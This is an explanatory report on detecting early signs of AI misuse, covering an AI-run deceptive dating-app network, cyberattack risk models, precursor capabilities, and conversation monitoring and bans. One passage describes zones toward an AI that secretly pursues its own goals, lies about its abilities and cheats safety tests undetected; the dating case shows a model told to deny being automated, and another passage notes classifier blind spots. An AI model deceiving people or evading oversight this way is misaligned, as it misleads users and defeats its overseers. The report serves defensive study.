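# Early warning of AI misuse: finding and using indicators before capabilities become dangerous

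## What early warning of AI misuse means and why it is hard

Early warning of AI misuse is the attempt to notice that deliberate harm involving AI is likely to get worse, while someone can still prevent or limit the damage. The signs come from how people use AI systems and from what those systems can do. AI companies, government institutes, police forces and independent researchers all do part of this work. Most of what they find is mundane, such as people asking a chatbot to write scam messages or fix malicious code that does not run. It is unclear whether such uses help predict more serious ones, and whether anyone could act on that information in time.

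### A network of dating apps

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, operated most of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, it played more than 4,700 invented characters, who talked with at least 25,000 people. It sent roughly 2.36 million messages, or about 90 per person if the number of people was close to 25,000.

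The studio targeted users in the United States and charged them for these conversations. Messages used up a quota, which users refilled with coins bought in the app. The studio instructed Claude never to admit that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to lead each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and profile visits and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

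About one profile in four belonged to a real person. The studio recruited gig workers to take live video calls and follow users back on social media, which Claude could not do, and their presence made the other profiles believable. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies at a time to the workers, who tapped one to send.

Anthropic calls the network a "cousin" of a case from the year before. In that case, Anthropic followed a lead from an independent researcher to a Telegram bot that wrote messages for romance scammers and had over 10,000 monthly users (Anthropic, 2025). The bot's makers advertised Claude as its "high EQ model", the one for emotionally intelligent replies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published in February 2026, describes an intermediate case, a fake dating agency run from Cambodia and aimed at young men in Indonesia. Its operators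 typed some prompts into ChatGPT by hand and left other conversations to an automated chatbot, a mixture OpenAI thought unusual.

In Anthropic's judgement, the 2026 network used no new technique and differed from the Telegram bot in its scale. The published numbers do not quite allow that comparison, because the 10,000 were the bot's users, presumably mostly scammers, while the 25,000 were the network's targets. Anthropic gives no count of the people the bot's users wrote to. The role of humans did clearly change. In 2025 a scammer handled each conversation and asked the bot for the next line, whereas in 2026 the model held thousands of conversations by itself and the studio paid people only to do the rest.

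### The basic terms

Misuse means the use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm on purpose. The definition includes purpose because the text alone often doesn't show whether a use is misuse. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, whose customers know they are talking to a machine, and Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the charging was visible in any single exchange. The studio is a threat actor, a person or group that carries out or prepares deliberate harm. Anthropic is a provider, a company that runs an AI model and can see how its users use it. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has no provider in this sense, so nobody is in a position to see how it is used.

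Uplift is how much more harm an actor can do with AI than without it. Anthropic looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The dating apps should be compared with a studio that pays people to write all 2.36 million messages. People ran romance scams before chatbots existed, so such a studio is possible, but it would spend far more on wages. The uplift therefore seems to be almost entirely in scale. To measure it, we would need to know the labour cost and how much users lost, but Anthropic's account of the case gives the numbers of messages and people without any financial figures.

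A leading indicator is an observable sign that tends to change before the harm occurs. A lagging indicator, such as complaints from cheated users, changes only once the harm has begun. The same observation can be both. The Telegram bot was a lagging indicator of the scams its customers were already running and, in retrospect, a leading indicator of the automated network that came later. The term "leading" therefore only makes sense in relation to a specific harm.

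Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the harm it warns of. If Anthropic's August 2025 report counts as the warning and the April 2026 activity as the harm, the lead time was about eight months. This is probably an overestimate, because the apps may have been running for some time before the two weeks Anthropic measured.

### What a crude use reveals

This kind of early warning rests on the idea that a crude but already profitable use of AI shows who is adopting the technology, for which step of their work, and what still stops them. In the dating case, a software business with its own developers used AI for conversation. It still needed people for live video calls and for the real social media account. Either could be the bottleneck, the step in a harmful plan that most limits how often it succeeds or how far it spreads. Watching whether operators still hire people for video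 calls could therefore give advance notice of the next version of this fraud.

An indicator is stronger when it shows that the misuse makes money. A forum post boasting about a criminal AI tool is weak evidence, because the tool may not work, but a studio that keeps buying messages by the million has presumably checked that they bring in more than they cost. Mundane uses are also informative. In one scam network that OpenAI disrupted, operators used ChatGPT to run fake personas and translate messages to targets, but also to draft internal announcements and keep records of what looked like recruitment and staff discipline. This office work harms nobody directly, but it suggests that the organisation has made AI part of its routine and would probably adopt a better model quickly.

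Watching for crude, profitable misuse gives the best warning of a more serious harm when that harm would grow out of the same trade and involve the same sort of people. Nobody earns a living from small biological attacks, so biological misuse, the most feared kind, may have no such precursor to watch.

### Too early and too late

Even if someone had read the 2025 bot correctly, they would still have had to decide what to do about it. This difficulty is much older than AI. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge's dilemma is that people could easily change a technology while it is young, but they can't yet predict its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

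A developer that publishes an open-weight model cannot recall it, whatever people later learn about its uses. A provider that monitors how its model is used can also act too late. Anthropic found that a customer, probably a consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the engineering. The ban did not stop the surveillance, because the finished platform ran on the service's own premises with locally installed models.

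In AI policy, this problem is now framed as the "evidence dilemma". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe it in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt measures that do not work or that do harm, and may then be stuck with them. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they leave people exposed to harm.

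The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's dilemma, in which waiting makes a technology harder to control, but it also counts the harm people suffer during the wait and gives more weight to the damage a mistaken early action can do. The information problem is also worse for AI than for most technologies Collingridge could have had in mind, because AI changes quickly while researchers are studying it. Bengio and colleagues report that the coding tasks AI agents could reliably finish grew within a year from under 10 minutes of human work to about half an hour. The tasks have become considerably longer since then. By the time a careful study of harm from one generation of models appears, criminals may well be using the next.

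Leading indicators are attractive because they provide some of the evidence sooner, but early evidence is nearly always weaker than later evidence. Someone still has to decide how much certainty to require before acting, and that decision should depend on how much harm false alarms and missed threats would each cause.

### Why past warnings look clearer than they were

The story of the Telegram bot and the dating apps is flawed as evidence for early warning because the bot of 2025 looks like an obvious forerunner only once we know about the network of 2026. Nothing marked it out as the case to follow for someone reading Anthropic's report in August 2025. It was one of four fraud cases in the report, alongside a shop for stolen credit cards, a service for synthetic identities and a tool that profiled victims from stolen data. The report also covered a British seller of ransomware (malicious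 software that locks files until the victim pays) and an apparent Chinese espionage campaign against Vietnam.

The classic account of this predicament is *Pearl Harbor* by Roberta Wohlstetter (1962), an analyst at the research organisation RAND. She asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised a country that could read top-secret Japanese codes and had many warnings of danger. She explained it by distinguishing signals, the clues that point to the coming event, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading material around them. Investigators who know about the attack can easily pick out the signals, but before it happens, she wrote, a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". On her account, more information would not necessarily have helped, because it would also have brought more noise.

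Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, as he recalls in *Hindsight bias*, and he turned her historical observation into an experiment. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable once its outcome is known. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the real one, and for three of those groups the sentence was false. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome.

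Students who did not know the result of the war put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. False reports had a similar effect. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won put the probability of that outcome at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who had not been told the result. In all 24 such comparisons across the events Fischhoff studied, students who had read an outcome rated it as more probable, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also changed how relevant they thought details in the passage were. In a Hebrew-speaking group, students rated the relevance of the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 on a seven-point scale if they had read of a British victory and at 4.11 if they had read of a Gurkha one. This illustrates Wohlstetter's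 point that the same fact can look like a signal or like noise depending on the outcome.

Fischhoff next tested whether people can set the bias aside. He gave 80 students an outcome and told them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points more likely, nearly as large an increase as before. Another 94 students guessed how students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who had been told an outcome overestimated by 8.7 points how likely the uninformed students had thought it was. Anyone who blames an official for missing a warning is making the same kind of judgment.

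Attempts to replicate these well-known experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, lists three replications. One, from 2021 with 890 participants, found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The atlas records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. The size of the bias in any given setting is therefore uncertain, and it would be rash to apply Fischhoff's percentages to AI policy.

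Psychology is only one reason for caution. Another is that someone who starts from a known harm and searches backwards will find forerunners but miss the equally suggestive cases that led nowhere. Even an unbiased historian who worked this way would overrate the warnings. The remedy is to collect the signs first, including those that came to nothing, and only then look at what followed.

### Can it, does anyone, does it hurt?

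Much confusion about AI misuse comes from conflating three questions: whether a model can be misused in a particular way, whether anyone is misusing it that way, and whether that misuse is causing serious harm. Each question requires a different kind of evidence, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to another.

Tests give imperfect evidence of what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Even a perfect test of capability would not show how people will use the model. Anthropic makes this point about its biology evaluations, which can provide evidence of a capability but cannot show that anyone would use it to develop a weapon.

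Evidence that someone is using AI for worrying research does not show that the AI can contribute much to it. Anthropic describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on how a dangerous bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can help scientists recognise a pandemic strain early, but it can also help someone make one. Anthropic does not assert that the researcher meant harm. Its safeguards had confined the work to its weakest models, and it judged their contribution to be mostly clerical.

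Evidence of harm has to be gathered separately from evidence of what a model can do and how it is used. For scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, Bengio and colleagues find that the harms are well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain scarce. Such data can be missing even when a provider has studied a case closely, as with the dating network. The model held conversations with at least 25,000 people, but evidence of what they lost, in money or otherwise, would have to come from them, their banks or the police.

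## Tracing the path from today's misuse to the feared harm

There is far more AI misuse than anyone could follow closely, so people who want early warning have to choose what to watch. They can work backwards from the harm they fear. They name the actor who would cause it, list the steps that actor would have to complete, and look for the bottleneck. Then they ask what an outsider would notice if AI made the bottleneck step easier. The suggestion to watch whether dating-app operators still hire people for video calls comes from this kind of reasoning.

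Engineers in other dangerous industries have long worked this way, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts from a single event, such as a failed component, and works forward through its possible consequences. Working backwards is well suited to choosing indicators because it excludes signs unrelated to the harm in question, though working forwards is better at finding harms nobody had anticipated.

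### The risk formula

Murray and his co-authors mostly work at SaferAI, a research organisation that tries to measure the risks of AI in numbers. For a given kind of attack, they multiply four factors:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

An attempt succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so the third factor is the product of each step's success rate among attackers who completed the previous step.

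To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that 100 actors each attempt a three-step crime 10 times a year. The steps succeed at rates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, so each attempt has a 0.05 chance of success. The 1,000 attempts then lead to 50 completed crimes a year. Each costs the victim $200,000, for a total of $10 million in annual harm. The table shows what happens if AI changes one factor at a time.

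| Change (all figures invented) | Successes per year | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | $10 million |
| First step rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 90 | $18 million |
| Second step rises from 0.2 to 0.6 | 150 | $30 million |
| Number of actors rises from 100 to 200 | 100 | $20 million |

The first two changes each add 40 percentage points to a success rate, but the change to the second step increases harm much more. Harm grows in proportion to each step's success rate, and the second step's rate triples, from 0.2 to 0.6, while the first step's rate less than doubles, from 0.5 to 0.9. The second step is the bottleneck because its success rate has the most room to improve. Perfect help could at most double the harm if given with the first step and multiply it by five if given with the second, whereas there is no such limit on how much harm could grow with the number of actors.

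The changes also compound. If all three happened together, the harm would reach $108 million a year, compared with only $48 million if the three separate increases were simply added up. SaferAI's researchers therefore object to safety policies that test each dangerous capability by itself. Each capability could stay below the level that causes concern while the combination exceeded it.

### Nine hacking scenarios

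In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the formula to hacking. Their method has six steps, and the first is to choose scenarios, each of which combines an actor, a target and a method of attack. They ranked actors on an existing five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the most capable state agencies, and settled on nine scenarios:

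- phishing (deceptive messages) by amateurs
- data theft, and the theft of access to companies' networks, at the second level
- attacks that flood a service with traffic, and ransomware against small and against large companies, at the third
- sabotage of small and of large infrastructure sites at the fourth
- espionage at the fifth

They paired small targets with large ones to see whether AI would let the same attackers take on better-defended victims.

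Next they built a model of each scenario. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, and generally kept only those whose failure would make the whole attack fail. Third, they used incident statistics and past cases to estimate a baseline for every factor, assuming AI gives attackers no real help. An expert reviewed each model.

The fourth step was to find key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as test scores, used to estimate a risk that nobody can measure directly, in this case AI's effect on real attacks. Murray and colleagues looked at two dozen tests of hacking skill and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or were marked by another AI. They kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and the fastest human team's time on each gives a rough measure of its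 difficulty. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Neither test measures skill at deceiving people, so even the estimates for phishing depend on how well an AI solves technical problems. The researchers acknowledge this gap, which is serious because so much present misuse consists of deception.

In the fifth step, experts connected the test scores to the factors in the formula. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine joined a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. The nine considered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. They imagined attackers with an AI that could solve a given test task and every easier one, then estimated, for example, how many attackers there would be or how often a particular step would succeed. Each answer included a best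 guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert gave 50 such answers. Repeating this for every scenario would have taken too long, so for the other eight the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to generate estimates in the roles of five imaginary experts. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

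The last step was to combine the estimates by simulation. A computer drew a value for each factor from the range that one expert considered plausible, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times with different experts. The result was a spread of possible annual losses, which showed how uncertain the experts were.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. It was significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the two tests. Models have improved a lot since then, so the second estimate is probably more relevant now. No single factor explained most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more.

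Seven out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, and most of the estimates came from simulated experts. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times larger. The human answers also had problems. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and their results support that advice.

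The method is more useful for early warning than the numbers are. Because the experts link test scores to harm in advance, a new model's score can give a rough indication of risk before anyone has misused the model. A provider could set an alert threshold on that score, low enough to leave time to prepare. People can also check the link against actual harm. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in losses from ransomware and the losses do not change, something in it needs correcting, and the list of factors makes the error easier to find.

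### Where attackers spend their effort

A step can also be a bottleneck because it takes a lot of time or skill, even if it nearly always works. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for such bottlenecks in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They think the main danger of AI in hacking is that it could drastically cut the time or skill needed for stages that used to demand a great deal of it. Those demands have largely limited the most complex attacks to well-funded groups.

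The researchers started from a catalogue of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, compiled by Google's threat intelligence staff. Attackers had tried to use AI to look up published software flaws and the staff of target organisations, write malicious scripts, make fraudulent emails more persuasive, and find sensitive documents in stolen data. The researchers used the catalogue and records of past breaches to choose seven typical kinds of attack. They compare the seven to the basket of goods that statisticians use to track inflation, because repeated measurements could show how AI changes the cost of an attack over time.

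To find where the costs lie, the researchers asked ten of Google's own specialists in offensive security to price 13 famous attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the WannaCry ransomware. For each phase of an attack, the specialists estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

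Weaponisation, the preparation of malicious code and other tools for the attack, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance, the gathering of information about the target, was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. Installing the malicious software on the victim's machines took only about 3%. Because the sample is so small, a single case can change the dollar averages greatly. The attackers' final phase cost $525,000 on average with the SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020 included, and $16,500 without it. Most criminals also pay themselves less than Google pays its engineers, although that affects the totals more than the shares.

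Rodriguez and colleagues then gave an AI model 50 unpublished hacking challenges that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks. The model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11, and the researchers judged that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale. The model is long out of date, so its overall score is little guide to present risk, but the pattern of its successes is more interesting. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and identification, 30% on writing malicious software, 11% on gathering information, and only 6% on exploiting software flaws. Evaluators had paid most attention to exploiting flaws and had often neglected evasion, so anyone who looked only at the popular tests would have underestimated the model's usefulness to an attacker.

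In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues prefer success rates to costs because they think success rates may apply more widely to other kinds of harm. The choice affects which step looks important. Some of SaferAI's models give reconnaissance a success rate of 100%, since an attacker who finds no target never starts. If AI makes reconnaissance cheaper, these models count more attempts per actor but leave the step's success rate unchanged. An analyst who used them to find the hardest step would overlook reconnaissance, which is one of the two most expensive phases in Google's study. It therefore seems wise to check both how often each step fails and how much it costs.

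### How a criminal technique grows

The formula shows what happens when 100 actors become 200, but not why their number would double. To explain that, an analyst needs an account of how a new criminal technique spreads. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses a six-stage account from *Silicon den*, in which Anderson, Clayton and colleagues treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. In a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers in Cambridge, they compare online criminals to technology start-ups with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". No investor will fund these criminals, so they have to pay for growth out of profits.

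A technique first needs preconditions that make it possible. People who want to try it face barriers to entry, such as a skill they lack. Those who get past them look for pathways to scale, and most run into bottlenecks that slow their growth. They get further when defenders are absent or ineffective. Eventually the technique reaches saturation, when too many criminals compete for the same victims or resources.

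AI-written messages in romance scams fit this account well. The preconditions were dating platforms, online payments and models that write fluently. The barrier to entry was the ability to write convincingly to a stranger, perhaps in a foreign language, and users of the 2025 Telegram bot could pay to get around it. Automation gave the dating-app studio of 2026 a pathway to scale, and its bottleneck was the live video call. Defence was weak because the provider could not spot the deception in any single exchange. On saturation, Hughes and colleagues studied posts on cybercrime forums up to July 2026 and found scammers complaining that people had grown wary of automated chats or had turned to companion chatbots instead.

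The signs to watch differ by stage. While the barrier to entry is falling, the sign might be a market in tools for beginners. At the bottleneck, it might be the wages of people who take video calls, or the price of software that fakes a face live on camera. Near saturation, the income from each victim should fall. That sign is ambiguous, since lower returns can drive some scammers out of business and lead others to contact more people. Hughes and colleagues saw a similar increase in volume among people who fill websites with text to earn advertising money. As their income per page fell, they turned to AI to produce more pages.

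Fitting a completed case into six stages is easy, and hindsight bias makes the fit look better than it is. Anderson and colleagues write only that their approach "may help predict" cybercrime. A fairer test would be to assign a current misuse to a stage, predict in writing which obstacle will be overcome next, and check the prediction a year later.

The forum research and the Google study differ on whether programming holds attackers back, but they can both be right because they cover different actors. Hughes and colleagues conclude that programming was never the bottleneck for ordinary cybercriminals, who mostly reuse other people's code, and that AI coding tools have therefore changed little for them. Google's specialists found that preparing the code and tools was the most expensive part of an attack, but their study estimated the costs of 13 exceptional attacks, several of them by states,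 whereas the forums are full of people running small frauds. It is therefore important to identify the actor before looking for the bottleneck, because an AI that writes better malicious code could remove a bottleneck for a state agency and do almost nothing for a romance scammer.

### Zones of precursor capabilities

The methods so far focus on the attacker, whereas Pistillo and Stix (2024), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, focus on the AI model in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*. A precursor capability is a less dangerous ability that a model is expected to show before a dangerous one. Pistillo and Stix define it more strictly as a "but for" skill, one without which the dangerous act would be impossible. They give the example of a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief must be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools and knowledge of how locks work. These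 in turn require the ability to see or feel the vault and to hold the tools.

They arrange such skills in zones that lead towards a red line, the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable without safeguards. A skill in a later zone requires its precursors in earlier ones. Their only detailed example is an AI that secretly pursues its own goals, which is not misuse but shows how the zones work. In the earliest zone, the model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Later it can reason that people have power over it, and then that it is less likely to achieve its goals if they discover them. After that it can act covertly and lie about its abilities, at first under weak supervision and then under strong. In the final zone, it can cheat on safety tests without anyone noticing.

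Pistillo and Stix want developers to tell government AI safety institutes about each precursor as soon as internal tests find it. They write that this information now often comes out only when a model is released. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, adds that companies should tie their if-then commitments (promises to take a stated measure if a stated sign appears) to a standard list of precursors.

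Checking whether a model has a skill that the harm requires is more useful for reassurance than for alarm. A model that lacks the skill cannot do the harm alone. If the model has the skill, that may mean very little, since many who have the skills to do harm never do it. Skills in the early zones give a long lead time but would cause many false alarms, because they have so many harmless uses. Skills in the late zones are more specific to the harm but leave less time to react.

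A person who misuses a model can supply the skills it lacks, as the dating-app studio did for video calls. This complication does not arise in the example of the secretive AI. A model could therefore be dangerous when a skilled person uses it, even if it still lacks several of the listed precursors. An analyst would have to draw up a separate list of precursors for each kind of actor.

Pistillo discusses the main objection, that researchers may understand AI capabilities too poorly to list them in order, and that the capabilities may appear too quickly for any list to keep up. An international standard usually takes about three years to develop. He replies that experts could start with the parts they agree on and settle a first version through an industry body, which would be faster. This answers the concern about speed fairly well but does less to address the lack of understanding, because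 experts are most likely to agree on the precursors they already expect, which leaves out the unexpected ones that the objection is about.

### When danger takes another route

All these methods assume that danger arrives by the expected steps. In the invented crime from earlier, the second step succeeds 20% of the time. Suppose AI opens up another way past the same obstacle that works 50% of the time, and attackers can try both. If the two ways succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 0.2 + 0.5 − (0.2 × 0.5), or 0.6. The harm rises from $10 million to $30 million a year, as it did when the original method improved, but a test of the original method would show no change. SaferAI's models use the same calculation to allow for alternatives within a step, but they can include only the alternatives that somebody has listed.

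A precursor ability gives early warning only if it appears before the dangerous one, but a new model may acquire both during the same training. The only lead time is then between the developer's tests and the first misuse. It may be short, and it is zero if the developer publishes the model's weights without testing it.

Some harms are missing from the lists. SaferAI's researchers favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and Google's chose frequent and severe kinds of attack. Both choices are reasonable, but they make unprecedented attacks unlikely to appear among the scenarios. SaferAI also measures harm in dollars, for simplicity. A sexual deepfake can cause great distress without any recorded financial loss, so a model of this kind would give it almost no weight. Hughes and colleagues consider the use of AI for harassment a more urgent problem than its use in traditional cybercrime.

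For everyday cybercrime and fraud, the assumption has held up reasonably well so far. The forum research found that criminals mostly used AI in schemes they were already running and had not developed distinctive new ones. Predicting which step matters has been harder. Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI coding tools had turned beginners into capable hackers, although beginners had obtained the tools and many people had expected them to have this effect.

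For biological weapons, there is much less evidence to check the assumption against. SaferAI intends its method to cover them but has done most of its testing on hacking. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk without AI. But that lack of attacks cannot show which steps a future attacker would take, so the path has to come almost entirely from expert judgement. A warning system for biological misuse should therefore depend less on any single path than a system for fraud does.

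Analysts can reduce the problem with little effort. For every step on a path, they can ask themselves, and people who did not draw up the path, how else someone might get past that step. They can also keep a record of incidents that match none of their scenarios. If such incidents become more common, the scenarios need revising, even if no indicator on the expected path has been triggered.

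## Watching how people use deployed models

Providers have a view of misuse that nobody else has, because someone who wants a model's help with malicious code has to ask for it before using it. The provider may therefore see an attack being prepared before the victim knows about it. But users send millions of messages a day, most of them presumably harmless, and no team could read them all. Providers need ways to pick out the few that suggest misuse, and every method they have tried misses some.

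### Classifiers and their mistakes

Monitoring relies heavily on classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. Anthropic uses them to detect harmful conversations and block some of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) checked these classifiers against a Claude model, which rated a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. Across groups of similar conversations, the correlation between the model's ratings and the classifiers' flags was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

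The disagreements exposed both false alarms and missed violations. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with job applications, programmers with questions about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how hard a character could hit. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbid. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group, which involved unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Because the researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, the comparison could not reveal harmful conversations that both systems missed.

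As the dating-app case showed, even a perfect review of each conversation on its own would miss some misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a meaningful share of threat activity falls in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. That context is often in other conversations or accounts.

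### Grouping conversations to find the unexpected

Tamkin and colleagues built Clio to find patterns that nobody had specified in advance. An AI model first describes one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. A second model converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and a standard method called k-means uses these to sort the descriptions into groups. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and short description. Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse from broad topics to narrow ones. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, it identified the right category 94% of the time. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

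Grouping conversations can expose coordination between accounts. In one case, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, found a network of automated accounts, and banned it. Anthropic also ran Clio after releasing a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, because it could not anticipate every way people might misuse the new ability. Monitoring of this kind can catch some misuse that analysts would miss by working backwards from a harm they already fear.

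However, the method needs many similar conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. It is therefore much better suited to detecting spam and fraud than a lone attacker who asks a few questions.

In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) published early results from the first outside studies to use the tool, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations without seeing them. They were studying ordinary use, but some of the clusters of conversations that emerged consisted of misuse. Anthropic passes such findings to its safety staff.

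According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the model's descriptions tend to overstate harm, partly because its instructions favour labels that clearly name harmful behaviour. If asked to find a problem in every conversation, the model will supply one. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups, so a group that seems to grow from one month to the next may not have grown. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. An analyst could use open-ended grouping to discover a new misuse, then write a classifier for it and track how many conversations it flags.

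### Investigators and bans

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how human investigators get leads from detection tools, colleagues, outside partners and public sources. The investigators work out what a user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who they were. Then they ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve the classifiers, and share relevant findings with governments and other companies. OpenAI has a similar team of analysts, investigators and security engineers. Their work is slow, but investigators can connect a harmless-looking request to a known criminal group, which a classifier reading one conversation cannot do.

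The number of bans is a poor indicator of misuse. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many, in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Misuse is very unlikely to have grown that much in six months. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, and it rises when detection improves or when one spammer opens thousands of accounts. We also can't tell from appeals how many bans were mistaken, because most banned users never appealed. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed.

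Banning an account also stops the provider from observing the person behind it. An investigator who wants to learn where an operation is heading therefore has a reason to delay the ban, but delay lets the operation continue.

### A year of banned hackers

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to derive indicators of misuse from account bans. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers selected these from a larger set of accounts banned for that reason because Anthropic knew enough about each one to identify the techniques involved.

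Anthropic summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue that SaferAI's researchers used for their hacking scenarios. The resulting 13,873 observations covered 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, which are the broader aims that techniques serve, such as gaining entry or stealing data. The median account used AI for 16 techniques.

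Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or getting from one machine to others inside a breached network. The techniques were also mostly familiar. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which published some of the results first, found that a median of 55 known malicious programs already did what the users were asking for. Less than 2.5% of the observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with one known example or none. That share would be worth tracking, because a rise would suggest that AI had begun to help attackers do things they could not simply copy.

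### Why the risk score adds

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts. Threat, worth up to 35 points, covers the user's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection, along with other intelligence about them. Vulnerability, worth up to 35, covers how far the model could enable the harm and which interface the user had, with more points for interfaces that make automation easy. Impact, worth up to 30, covers actual or potential consequences.

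Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, as does SaferAI's. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so that a zero for one factor doesn't make the whole score zero. They give the example of someone who clearly means harm and has used Claude to build working malware, but has no known victim. Multiplying by an impact of zero would make the whole risk zero, just when a warning would be most useful. Their other example is a novice who accidentally produces a self-spreading attack while experimenting, which a provider would want to know about even though intent is zero.

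Adding the scores can produce a different ranking from multiplying them. Suppose the malware author gets 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, while a petty offender gets 10 for each. Addition gives the malware author 60 and the petty offender 30. Multiplication gives the malware author zero and the petty offender 1,000, so the petty offender ranks higher.

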